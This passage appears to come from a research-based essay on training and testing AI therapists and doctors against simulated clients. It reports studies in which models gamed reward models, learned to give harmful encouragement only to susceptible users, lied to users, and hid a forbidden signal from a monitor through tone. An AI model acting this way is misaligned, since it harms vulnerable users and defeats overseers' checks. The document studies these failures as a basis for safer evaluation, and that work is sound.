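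Using a bigger model as the simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind their best role-player with a newer one of the same size, then with one more than twice as large. Assistants trained against these two simulators beat the untrained assistant 60.0% and 63.3% of the time, close to the 61.3% achieved with the original model. With simulators fine-tuned on real users, the win rates were 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% for models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

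The researchers' explanation is that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts people's messages better. If that's right, a developer should spend money on collecting real conversations before paying for a bigger simulator. A developer with no records of teenagers' conversations to fine-tune on would have to use the role-player.

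### Trying the helper on an unfamiliar simulator

A study with hundreds of people is too expensive to repeat after every round of training, so Suh and colleagues propose a cheaper check in which each assistant is tested on simulators it was not trained against. One of these was a second simulator, fine-tuned on a separate set of conversations. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
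|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player. When tested with either fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on the role-player scores about ten points lower than the other. A developer could have found this gap before any person tried the assistants, and people also preferred the higher-scoring assistant.

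The researchers also compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with a role-player that used real openings. When both talked to the fine-tuned simulator, their scores fell as conversations got longer, but the second assistant's fell faster. Its training had included no awkward follow-up questions, so each one moved the conversation further from what it had been trained on. A test that stops after one or two turns would understate this decline.

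The check is better at ranking assistants than at measuring progress. Even with the fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with the role-player scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, yet people liked the two about equally. Training and testing used the same kind of score, so some of those 12 points may come from learning what the judges score highly. A pass can also mislead if both simulators share a fault. So a sharp drop with a new simulator is a good reason to distrust a helper, but the lack of one is only mildly reassuring.

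Even a simulator that learned from real users can become unreliable while an assistant is trained against it. The fine-tuned simulator learned from people's replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suh and colleagues point out that as an assistant changes during training, it may steer conversations away from anything in that data, and the simulator then has to extrapolate.

They suggest starting each practice conversation from the middle of a real one and simulating only the next few turns, so that errors have little time to add up. In the earlier example, with an error of 0.02 per turn, cutting the simulation from ten turns to two lowers the bound from 11% of the maximum score to 3%. But a helper that sees only two turns ahead can't learn to ask questions that help much later, and good therapy and diagnosis depend on such questions.

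Developers could also release the improved helper to some users, record what they say and retrain the simulator on it, which is similar to DAgger. But in therapy, this would expose real clients to a helper that is still in training.

### When the reward is the weak point

Even a perfect simulated client would not be enough if the score were faulty. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues found this problem when they trained an AI counsellor at the company Sword Health (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). Their score came from a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' judgments to predict which of two replies a psychologist would prefer.

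At first, the counsellor trained on stored conversations instead of with a simulated patient. It wrote the next reply in a conversation, and the reward model scored that reply. To check whether the counsellor was really improving, the researchers periodically tested it on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health support conversations.

The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The decline also appeared when two other models did the judging. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The counsellor also began asking several questions at once and ending replies with a question that offered two options. A client would soon notice these habits if they appeared in every reply, though hardly from a single one.

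About half of the combined drop across MindEval's five areas was in natural, unrepetitive communication, where the counsellor's score fell from 3.29 to 2.52. Its score for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. By this measure, training made the counsellor more irritating but not dangerous, even as its scores from the reward model used in training kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues then added a simulated patient, played by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and let the counsellor reply up to four times in each conversation. The MindEval score again rose and then fell as the reward kept climbing, even though the reward model could now take the counsellor's repetition into account. Because the weakness was in the reward model and not in the patient, this is not simulator exploitation in the strict sense. But a developer who watches only the reward can't tell whether the counsellor is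 exploiting the reward model, exploiting the simulated patient, or improving.

Correcting the reward model did not solve the problem. The researchers added about 15,000 examples of the bad habits to the reward model's original 30,000 or so training examples, then trained a new counsellor. That counsellor's reward and MindEval score diverged in the same way, mostly through different bad habits.

A method called Dynalize worked better. Every five training steps, a language model reads a sample of the counsellor's replies and looks for habits that the reward model seems to score highly. A judge model then deducts points for those habits in later replies. The counsellor finished with a score of 3.80 with Dynalize and 3.37 without it. The method can only catch habits after they appear, and only if a language model recognizes them as faults. If the model looking for habits and the judges scoring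 MindEval both miss the same bad habit, it could spread without lowering any score.

The counsellor was at its best partway through training, so stopping then would have avoided the decline without any new method. But nothing in the reward indicated when to stop, so a developer needs a separate measure to find that point. Using that measure to choose among saved versions is a form of selection, even without further training.

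### Training an AI doctor on 57,000 cases

The strongest case for training on simulated clients comes from medicine. In *ResidencyRL*, a Google study, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained an AI doctor based on Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 generated cases. Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash played the patients, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the scoring.

Each case starts with a random choice of age, background, personality and one of 81 medical conditions. A model writes a matching medical history and correct diagnosis, and a separate check rejects or repairs cases that make no medical sense. The simulated patient answers only one question at a time, in about 50 words or fewer, and can't see the doctor's reasoning or the scoring criteria. This makes it harder for the patient to confirm the doctor's guesses by accident.

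In 5,000 of the cases, the patient withholds a decisive fact. One such patient, Wendi, is a polite 33-year-old with swollen lips who says she takes a blood pressure pill but names it, lisinopril, only if the doctor asks. The doctor did ask, learned that she had started it two weeks earlier, and correctly identified the swelling as a reaction to the drug. Another 2,583 cases test safety with adversarial patients, who might play down the signs of an emergency and resist going to hospital.

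The score has the form

$$R=3\left(\tfrac{2}{9}D+\tfrac{3}{9}M+\tfrac{1}{9}C+\tfrac{1}{9}N+\tfrac{1}{9}Q+\tfrac{1}{9}S\right)-\text{penalties}$$

D is the quality of the diagnosis, and M is the quality of the treatment plan and other decisions about care. C stands for communication, N for the written notes, Q for how completely the doctor took the patient's history, and S for conversational style. Each is between 0 and 1. A dangerous recommendation subtracts 3 points, which is enough to cancel a perfect score.

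This design gives the AI less to gain from exploiting the patient. Five ninths of the positive score depends on a diagnosis and a plan that the judge compares with the facts of the case, and the patient's satisfaction doesn't change whether the diagnosis is correct. Therapy rarely has a correct answer of this kind, so its scores have to rely more on opinions about the conversation or on how the client seems to feel.

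On 200 new cases with adversarial patients, training changed the results as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Failed to ask a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended something unsafe for this patient | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The AI improved most clearly at asking the right questions. Its improvement in diagnosis is less certain, since the 95% intervals before and after training overlap and the gain with ordinary patients was small, from 86.4% to 88.4%. Even after training, the AI missed a warning sign in nearly a third of the adversarial cases. These tests also used the same scoring criteria as the training. Liévin and colleagues accept that the results mainly show that the AI learned to do what it was rewarded for, and they treat their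 tests on other material as the main evidence.

One of those tests, AMIE Mx, follows 120 simulated patients over three visits each. The score for reasoning about treatment rose from 80.1% to 88.4%, and the communication score rose from 83.7% to 92.2%. The combined score for diagnosis and management barely changed, from 90.4% to 90.7%. The training seems to have improved how the AI conducts a consultation more than how well it identifies a disease.

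The most convincing evidence comes from a blind comparison in which board-certified clinicians preferred the trained version to the untrained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. They judged it better at gathering information in 90.7% of cases and at planning treatment in 75.3%. These clinicians' opinions had played no part in the reward, so an AI that had merely learned to get high scores from Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been unlikely to be preferred so often.

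A clinician reading a consultation can tell whether the AI asked the right question, but not whether a real patient would have known the answer. Wendi, a simulated patient, named her pill as soon as the AI asked, but many real people would have to go and look. Training also lengthened the typical consultation from about 18 turns to 23, and some real patients would give up before the end. The penalty for long conversations starts only at 30 turns.

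Training an AI to draw out missing symptoms could fix much of one problem that Bean and colleagues found with medical chatbots. It may help less with the other, which was that people had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The score in *ResidencyRL* rewards a clear summary for the patient but doesn't measure what the person does next. Liévin and colleagues have not yet tested the trained AI with real patients, and they say such a test is needed to establish whether it is effective and safe.

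## Does repeated tuning on simulated results amount to optimizing outcomes?

A developer can use simulated clients to change an AI therapist without any reinforcement learning. Suppose a therapist trained only by imitation does badly with simulated teenagers. The developer rewrites its instructions, runs the test again, keeps the new version if the score has risen, and repeats this for months. The developer never trains the AI on a client's mood, but keeps each new version because it scores better with simulated clients. Selecting a helper by its effect on people is also outcome optimization. The developer may have chosen imitation because it gives no reward for manipulating clients, and could lose that protection without noticing. How much of the protection remains depends on what the score measures and how much selection the developer does.

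### From reading a score to training on it

Developers can use simulated results in several ways, listed here from the weakest influence on the helper to the strongest:

| Practice | What the developer does with the simulated results |
|---|---|
| Reporting a score | Publishes the result and leaves the helper alone |
| Fixing a fault | Reads the failed conversations and repairs a cause, such as never asking about alcohol |
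| Rewriting instructions | Tries new wording and keeps whatever raises the score |
| Choosing among versions | Trains many versions and releases the one with the highest score |
| Imitating the best conversations | Fine-tunes the helper on its own highest-scoring conversations |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts the helper directly towards replies that score well |

A developer who fixes a fault, such as an AI therapist's failure to ask about alcohol, has a reason for the change apart from the score, since any clinician would agree that a therapist should ask. The developer needs no such reason to keep whatever raises the score, and may never find out why the new wording helped. Even reporting a score becomes a kind of selection if the company releases only the versions that pass.

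Some training methods don't fit neatly into one row. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's AI doctor, AMIE, learned partly from transcripts of real medical visits and partly from conversations with itself. The same model played the doctor, the patient, a moderator who decided when the conversation was over, and a critic who knew the correct diagnosis. The critic commented on the doctor's replies, and the doctor then started again with the same patient. After two such revisions, the conversation went into the training data. Each cycle produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 medical conditions. AMIE learned to predict the doctor's next turn in them, as it did with the real transcripts, and the new version played all the parts in the next cycle.

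AMIE was trained by imitation, but it imitated an improved version of itself, and the critic's criteria defined improvement. This method falls between fixing faults and imitating the best conversations. Most of the criteria concerned the doctor's conduct, such as showing empathy, asking no more than one or two questions at a time, and asking enough questions to identify at least two likely diagnoses. The patient's mood was not a criterion, but one criterion, that replies should "facilitate further engagement from the patient", did concern an effect on the patient.

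When the doctor started again, it still had access to the earlier conversation, so it could ask about a symptom because that conversation already contained the answer. A model trained to copy the new conversation learns from a doctor who goes straight to the right question, but it isn't given the earlier conversation that prompted the question.

Tu and colleagues then compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors in text chats, using 149 cases and human actors as patients. The actors rated AMIE higher on 24 of 26 measures. The manner AMIE learned with simulated patients therefore also worked with people, at least with people following a script. The comparison can't show how much the simulated conversations contributed, because it didn't include a version of AMIE trained without them.

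### How far a choice can move a helper

Suppose a developer produces n versions of a helper by the same process, with random differences between them, and releases the one with the highest score. Every version the process could produce can be ranked from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best, and a version picked at random is equally likely to have any rank. The released version ranks below u only if all n versions do, which has probability uⁿ, so the probability density of its rank is n uⁿ⁻¹.

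The usual measure of the shift from one distribution to another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averages the logarithm of how much more likely each possibility has become:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 16 versions gives a shift of 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 2.6 bits, which is less information than three yes-or-no answers can convey. The shift grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

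When a language model writes n replies and a program picks the best, this formula gives an upper bound on the shift, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). Researchers had previously treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when all n replies are almost certain to differ. If a model has two possible replies, each equally likely, the shift can't exceed 0.69 nats, however many replies it writes. Likewise, if twenty versions of a helper are near copies of one another, choosing among them changes very little.

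The density n uⁿ⁻¹ is at most n, so choosing the best of n versions can't make any kind of version more than n times as likely to be released as picking one at random would. If one version in 1,000 manipulates its clients, a developer who releases the best of 16 will release a manipulative one at most 1.6% of the time.

This is a good argument that occasional tuning is mostly harmless. A helper needs a complicated set of habits to flatter only lonely clients, in words that each of them finds convincing, and 2.6 bits are far too few to specify those habits. A single choice between versions can select one that already has them, but can't create them.

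The argument is weaker for simple faults that many versions already have. If half the versions flatter their clients a little more than the rest, picking a flatterer takes only one bit of selection. The argument also weakens when the developer makes each round's versions by modifying the last winner, because the limits for each round add up. Ten rounds of choosing the best of 16 allow a shift of up to 18 nats, as much as a single choice among about 250 million versions.

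What the developer chooses matters as well:

| Choice | Limit on the shift |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 versions, once | 1.8 nats for the whole helper |
| Best of 16 versions, in each of ten rounds | 18 nats for the whole helper |
| Top sixteenth of conversations, kept for imitation | 2.8 nats for every conversation |
| Best of 16 replies, at each of 20 turns | 37 nats for every conversation |

The third figure is the logarithm of 16, because each conversation in the top sixteenth becomes 16 times as likely. Choosing among conversations can teach the helper to treat different clients differently, because it provides a new piece of information with every client, while choosing among versions provides only one small piece about how the helper behaves with everybody.

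### How much of the winner's lead is real

Selection also favours versions that the simulator overrates, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions whose true quality with real clients has a standard deviation of 2 points. The simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of 2 points and are unrelated to quality, so the simulated scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner leads the average version by about 5.3 points. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that lead on average, and the winner's true advantage is about 2.6 points.

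Running more conversations helps only up to a point. Suppose the scores of single conversations with the same version vary with a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Conversations with each version | Winner's lead in the test | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited, with a perfect simulator | 3.7 | 3.7 |

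Running more conversations removes chance variation but doesn't reduce the simulator's bias, so retesting the winner on the same simulator will mostly reproduce its inflated score. A second simulator with errors unrelated to the first's would put the winner's lead at about 2.6 points.

The winner in this example is still better than the average version, but this assumes that the simulator's errors are moderate and unrelated to quality. The earlier simulated client who responds too well to early reassurance violates that assumption. A version that reassured her early in 80% of conversations would score 8.6 in simulation and 5.4 with real clients, while an ordinary version would score about 7 with both. Testing more versions then makes the choice worse. If one version in 100 picks up this habit by chance, the top scorer in simulation will have it 18% of the time among 20 versions and 63% of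 the time among 100.

A simulator's high average accuracy does little to prevent tuning from exploiting its errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which an optimizer can learn to reach repeatedly. They propose searching for the behaviour on which the simulator and reality disagree most, and correcting the simulator there. This worked in their experiments on control tasks. Using it for therapy would require real clients to talk to the AI therapists that the simulator misjudges most.

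### Selection can reward influence that training ignored

Even if imitation gave no version of a helper a reason to influence clients, choosing among the versions could create one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem in learners that get no credit for later consequences. Its main example is a program that recommends news articles and tries to predict which ones users will click. The program can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Training that scores each prediction separately gives no credit for changing the users. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change them "hidden" because the program behaves as if it did not exist.

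The simplest of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent earns half a point more now by defecting, whatever it did last time, but cooperating adds a full point to its next reward. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Agents trained only on the current reward learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained populations of these agents and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Many of the agents now learned to cooperate. Their own training still gave them no credit for the next reward, but agents that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at copying time. Larger populations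 and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

Cooperation is harmless in this game. In therapy, the equivalent could be agreeing with a client early on because that makes her easier to please later. Imitation wouldn't reward the helper for this, but a developer would reward it by picking the version whose clients were happiest at the end.

The researchers saw a similar effect in a simulation of news recommendation. Selection among 20 recommenders made their predictions accurate sooner, but also changed the simulated users' interests faster and further. The experiment shows that selection exploits such changes where they are possible, but it can't show how easily real users change, because the simulated users were built to become more interested in whatever they saw.

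A developer who chooses once among 20 versions optimizes much less strongly than a program that repeatedly copies the best ones. Simulated clients also usually start afresh in each conversation, so changing a client in one conversation doesn't improve the AI's results in the next. But what the AI does to a client at turn three can still improve its results at turn 15 of the same conversation.

### Chatbots that learned whom to exploit

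When some simulated users reward bad advice, training on their ratings can produce a chatbot that gives bad advice only to those users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in several settings, including one in which users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking, gambling or anger. Each therapy conversation was a single message and reply. A small model, Llama-3-8B, rated the reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. Training made replies like the highest-rated sixteenth more likely and those like the lowest-rated sixteenth less likely, and the cycle repeated.

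At first, all the simulated users liked being encouraged in their bad habits, and within a few rounds the chatbot learned to encourage them. In one conversation, a trained chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to take medication from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, with notes describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice.

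The chatbot didn't need notes about gullibility to target susceptible users. In another run, half the users were susceptible and differed from the rest only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to target people who liked red. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no differently on these tests from the original.

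These results come from reinforcement learning, but Williams and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned the chatbot only on its best-rated conversations, though it learned more slowly and less reliably. Imitating the best-rated conversations is therefore not much safer than reinforcement learning when the ratings reward harm.

Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data only partly solved the problem. In the therapy setting, the judge removed many of them, but the chatbot could still learn to give harmful advice from the borderline cases that remained. In a setting where a booking tool kept failing, the filtering stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about having booked a ticket, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

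The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiments don't measure how many real people would. The chatbots were also small models from 2024. But a few such people are enough to produce the result, and a developer who looked at average scores would probably miss what was happening to them.

Two later studies extend the finding. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite a chatbot's instructions to raise the chatbot's score, without changing its weights. In one of their settings, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the researchers designed the score to reward agreeing with users who trusted AI advice. Under one set of winning instructions, the chatbot had to check its notes on each user's past behaviour. It was to explain the user's suspicion as a delusion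 or a reaction to stress if the user consulted professionals or checked facts, but confirm that the suspicion was true if the user followed advice without question.

Rewriting instructions can thus produce the same targeted behaviour as training, but anyone can read the resulting instructions, whereas a developer who picks one of 20 trained versions has no such text to read. Deleting the instructions that caused the behaviour reduced it and generally kept the useful changes, although the remaining wording sometimes still caused a little of it. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions scored as high as reinforcement learning, so rewriting instructions also seems to apply less optimization pressure.

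The other study, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), optimized language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9%, with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose by 7.5%, with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. A therapist's aims differ from a salesman's, but an instruction to be honest may be equally weak protection if the score rewards a client's approval.

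### Marking the therapist and not the client

A developer can object that all these scores measured an effect on somebody, whereas a test of professional conduct measures what the AI does. Suppose the judge model scores an AI therapist on whether it asked open questions, checked for suicidal thoughts and let the client find her own reasons to change. Making her feel better would not raise the score. Choosing the version with the highest score is then like hiring the trainee who did best in a practical exam.

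The objection is sound if the marks depend only on the AI's conduct. But judge models usually read the whole transcript, including the client's replies. If the client ends by thanking the therapist for changing her life, the judge may conclude that the therapist's earlier questions were good. Some criteria, such as collaboration or engagement, also depend partly on what the client does.

There is some evidence that scores for conduct depend on the client. In Rodriguez-Juan and colleagues' sessions, the same therapist scored lower with resistant patients than with cooperative ones. The therapist may have worked less skilfully with the resistant patients, but the scale also credits a therapist for the patient's cooperation.

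Even a small effect of this kind can change which version a developer releases. Suppose version A asks hard questions and deserves 7.0 for conduct, while version B flatters clients and deserves 6.7. Clients are grateful at the end of 40% of A's conversations and 90% of B's. The judge is meant to score only professional conduct, but it gives one point more when the client is grateful. A then averages 7.4 and B averages 7.6, so the developer releases B even though its conduct is worse.

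Developers can test whether the judge is rewarding the client's reaction by taking a finished conversation and changing only the client's last message, from grateful to doubtful. The therapist's last reply was written before that message, so its mark should stay the same. If the mark falls, the client's reaction is affecting it. Repeating the test on a few hundred conversations would show how large the effect is.

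Repeated tuning optimizes outcomes to the extent that the client's reaction affects the score, and the optimization gets stronger as the developer makes more choices based on that score. It directly optimizes only the simulator's prediction of an outcome. With a poor simulator, the developer selects for tricks that work only on simulated clients. A more realistic simulator reduces that problem, but it also makes tuning better at finding ways to influence real people, including ways that no therapist in the records used.

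### Approving a reply before the client answers

A method from Google DeepMind tries to keep a system from learning to steer events towards a high score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", change what each action can earn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step i gets credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval:

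$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}r_j\qquad\qquad\text{MONA: } r_i+a_i$$

The approval, a_i, is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. For an AI therapist, a clinician or judge model would read the conversation up to and including the therapist's question and, without seeing the client's answer, rate whether the question was a good idea. The therapist can still learn to ask questions that help much later, if the overseer can see why they would help.

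In one experiment, a model processed loan applications in two steps. It rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, the rewriting step was rewarded only for the monitor's score, not for the decision, and the model did not learn to signal nationality.

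The researchers then replaced the overseer's approval with a simulated result. A fixed copy of the model made the decision, the rewriting step received the same reward as that decision, and the hidden signal came back. This setup is similar to rewarding an AI therapist's reply according to how a simulated client responds. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval and place an overseer's own prediction near the safe end. If the AI simulates the rest of the episode and receives approval based on the result, they think most of the benefit is lost.

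In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend showing evaluators the simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before asking for ratings. They trained a shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. The ratings rose, but the real value of the customers' choices fell, because the chatbot learned to make false claims, such as that a television had the resolution the customer wanted. When customers instead rated the chatbot after seeing a simulation of what they had bought, both the ratings and the value of their choices rose.

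The two results are compatible because the simulated consequences in the shopping study came from a table of product facts, which nothing the chatbot said could alter. Simulated consequences could help an AI doctor in the same way if they depended on the patient's actual disease. But a therapist's words are supposed to change the client's mood, and the simulator takes those words as input when it predicts that mood, so an AI therapist could still raise the predicted mood by flattering the client.

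MONA would remove an AI therapist's reward for softening up a client at turn three to score well at turn 15, but it wouldn't prevent faults within a single reply, such as flattery, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. The Sword Health counsellor that Baldo and colleagues trained on stored conversations earned its reward one reply at a time, and it still learned to begin most replies with "Okay". A system trained with MONA also won't discover good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would improve the monitoring first.

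A developer who only chooses among versions can lose the benefit of MONA without realizing it. Suppose the judge approves or rejects each reply before seeing the client's answer, and the developer adds up each version's marks. A version that flatters clients early may have easier conversations afterwards, and so get higher marks at every later turn. The total then rewards the version's influence over the client, even though no single mark does. Krueger and colleagues found the same effect when selection favoured agents that had improved their own later rewards.

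They reduced the effect by moving agents between copies of the game, so that each agent's investment benefited the next agent to arrive. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Developers could try something similar with AI therapists. They would pool unfinished conversations between all the versions and their simulated clients, have every version write the next reply to each conversation, and have the judge score those replies without seeing what the client says next. If one version had made its clients easy to please, they would be equally easy for the other versions to please.

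In this arrangement, simulated clients put the therapist in unfamiliar situations, including the awkward ones that follow its mistakes, but their reactions never count towards the score. The developer gives up measuring how a whole conversation turns out and has to rely on the judge to recognize a good reply.

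## How much should simulated tests count in a decision to deploy?

A failure in a simulated test is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose a simulated teenager jokes that she won't be around for her exams, and the AI therapist wishes her luck with her revision. A clinician can read that reply and judge whether it was a mistake. The developer still has to check the failure, because the simulated client may have behaved in a way no real teenager would, or the judge model may have marked a reasonable reply as a failure. A clinician can type the teenager's part in a few different ways to check. If the AI therapist misses the joke again, the fault is real even if the simulator is poor.

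How much a pass should count depends on how often the test would catch a bad helper. A developer can roughly estimate this by running the test on deliberately bad versions, such as one told never to ask about suicide or one told to agree with whatever the client believes. If half of these versions pass, a pass for the real helper should count for little. A test that catches them all is more reassuring, but crude sabotage is easier to detect than a subtle fault that nobody thought to plant.

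A confirmed failure in simulated tests can be enough to stop a release, but a pass should only move the AI on to the next stage of testing.

### Keeping the evidence clean

Even a good test loses its value if the developer tunes the helper to it. Machine learning developers usually guard against this by holding back some of the test material. For an AI therapist, this means keeping a set of personas, and preferably a whole simulator, away from everyone who trains the therapist or writes its instructions. Holding back personas alone isn't enough. Suh and colleagues found that the problems with one of their assistants appeared only when they tested it with unfamiliar simulators.

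The developer should divide the material into practice and final test sets by case, not by conversation. If the sixteen-year-old with panic attacks appears in both sets, the helper will have practised on her for months before the final test. Cases by the same author also tend to be similar, so it is safer to have a different clinician write those for the final test.

Holding test material back works only if the developer seldom looks at the results. Suppose an unsafe helper has a 5% chance of passing the held-back test by luck, and the developer makes a small change and tries again after each failure. If the attempts are independent and the changes don't fix the problem, the chance that an unsafe version has passed is 40% after ten attempts and 64% after twenty. Developers should therefore log every time anyone looks at the held-back scores and publish the count with the result, because a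 pass on the first attempt is much better evidence than a pass on the twentieth.

If the held-back test reveals a dangerous fault, the developer should fix it. The personas that exposed the fault then become development material, so the next test needs new ones.

The developer can use different model families for the helper, the simulated client and the judge, and then repeat the test with the client's and judge's models swapped. If a helper leads in only one of the two runs, its lead may be due to which model played the client and which was the judge.

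None of these rules can correct an error that all the simulators share, so real people also have to talk to the helper. Checking each group of clients separately takes many people. With a success rate of about 62%, testing ten people from a group gives a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points, and testing fifty gives about 13. The developer therefore has to recruit extra people from small groups.

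### Planting faults in the simulator

Developers also need to test the simulator and the measures they use to judge it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted faults in simulated users and checked whether existing measures detected them. They started with records of real people working with AI agents on products such as web apps, games and designs. GPT-5.6 Terra then played each person twice with the same agent, once normally and once with a fault. One fault was an instruction to approve the agent's work even if it was broken.

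The researchers tried this with ten faults and three evaluation suites (sets of measures) adapted from earlier studies: SimulatorArena (by Dou and colleagues), VISTA and SWE-Together. A suite counted as catching a fault if at least one of its scores reliably fell.

| Fault in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
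| Stays critical even of good work | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stops too early | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| States all requirements at the start | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Drops the real user's requirements | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
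| Switches language | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Does the agent's debugging | Caught | Caught | Caught |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults, and VISTA caught five. All three missed the simulated user who favoured one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This fault is hard to see because each conversation looks normal on its own, and the bias appears only when someone compares the agents. Human raters who read pairs of conversations and tried to pick the faulty one did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 53% of the time for favouritism and 56% over all ten faults.

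Each suite's overall score was higher for the user who approved broken work than for the normal user in about two thirds of pairs. The equivalent in therapy would be a simulated client who thanks the AI therapist whatever it says. A developer who kept the highest-scoring simulated clients could end up with more clients like this.

Zhou and colleagues then built their own suite, which caught all ten faults. To detect favouritism, it ranked the agents by simulated users' reactions and compared that ranking with one based on real users' reactions. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), agreement between the two rankings fell by 0.04 when the simulated user had a favourite. The drop is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. When only a tenth of the sampled conversations were biased, the measure could hardly distinguish biased sets from unbiased ones.

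The new suite's perfect score should be treated with some caution, because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the suite after seeing what the other tests missed. The suite's measures of how closely simulated users resembled real ones as a group also failed in one case, giving better scores to conversations that stopped too early. The normal simulated user talked for longer than real people do, so cutting its conversations short made their length more realistic, which hid the fault.

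The study covers coding and design, and nobody seems to have repeated it with simulated therapy clients. A developer could do so with fairly little effort by making some clients faulty on purpose, such as one who feels better whatever the therapist says and another who reveals every secret in her first message. If the developer's realism scores aren't lower for these clients, a high score is little evidence that a client is realistic.

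Favouritism is a harder problem for the developer of a new AI therapist, because the measure that detected it requires a ranking from real users. Zhou and colleagues based their ranking on about 1,000 real sessions with each of nine agents. Before release, a developer may have at most a few hundred conversations with real people.

### Correcting many simulated conversations with a few real ones

A few real conversations can be more useful if the developer uses them to measure the simulator's error. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a general method for combining a small amount of reliable data with many predictions. Here the predictions are the results of simulated conversations.

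Suppose an AI therapist succeeds in 80% of a very large number of simulated conversations. For 200 cases chosen at random, the developer also has a result with a person. This might mean recruiting 200 clients and building a simulated version of each from an intake form. On these shared cases, the therapist succeeds with 62% of the people and 79% of their simulated versions. The simulator is therefore 17 points too optimistic, and the developer subtracts that from the overall figure:

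$$\hat{\theta}=\bar S_{\text{all}}+\left(\bar Y_{\text{shared}}-\bar S_{\text{shared}}\right)=80\%+(62\%-79\%)=63\%$$

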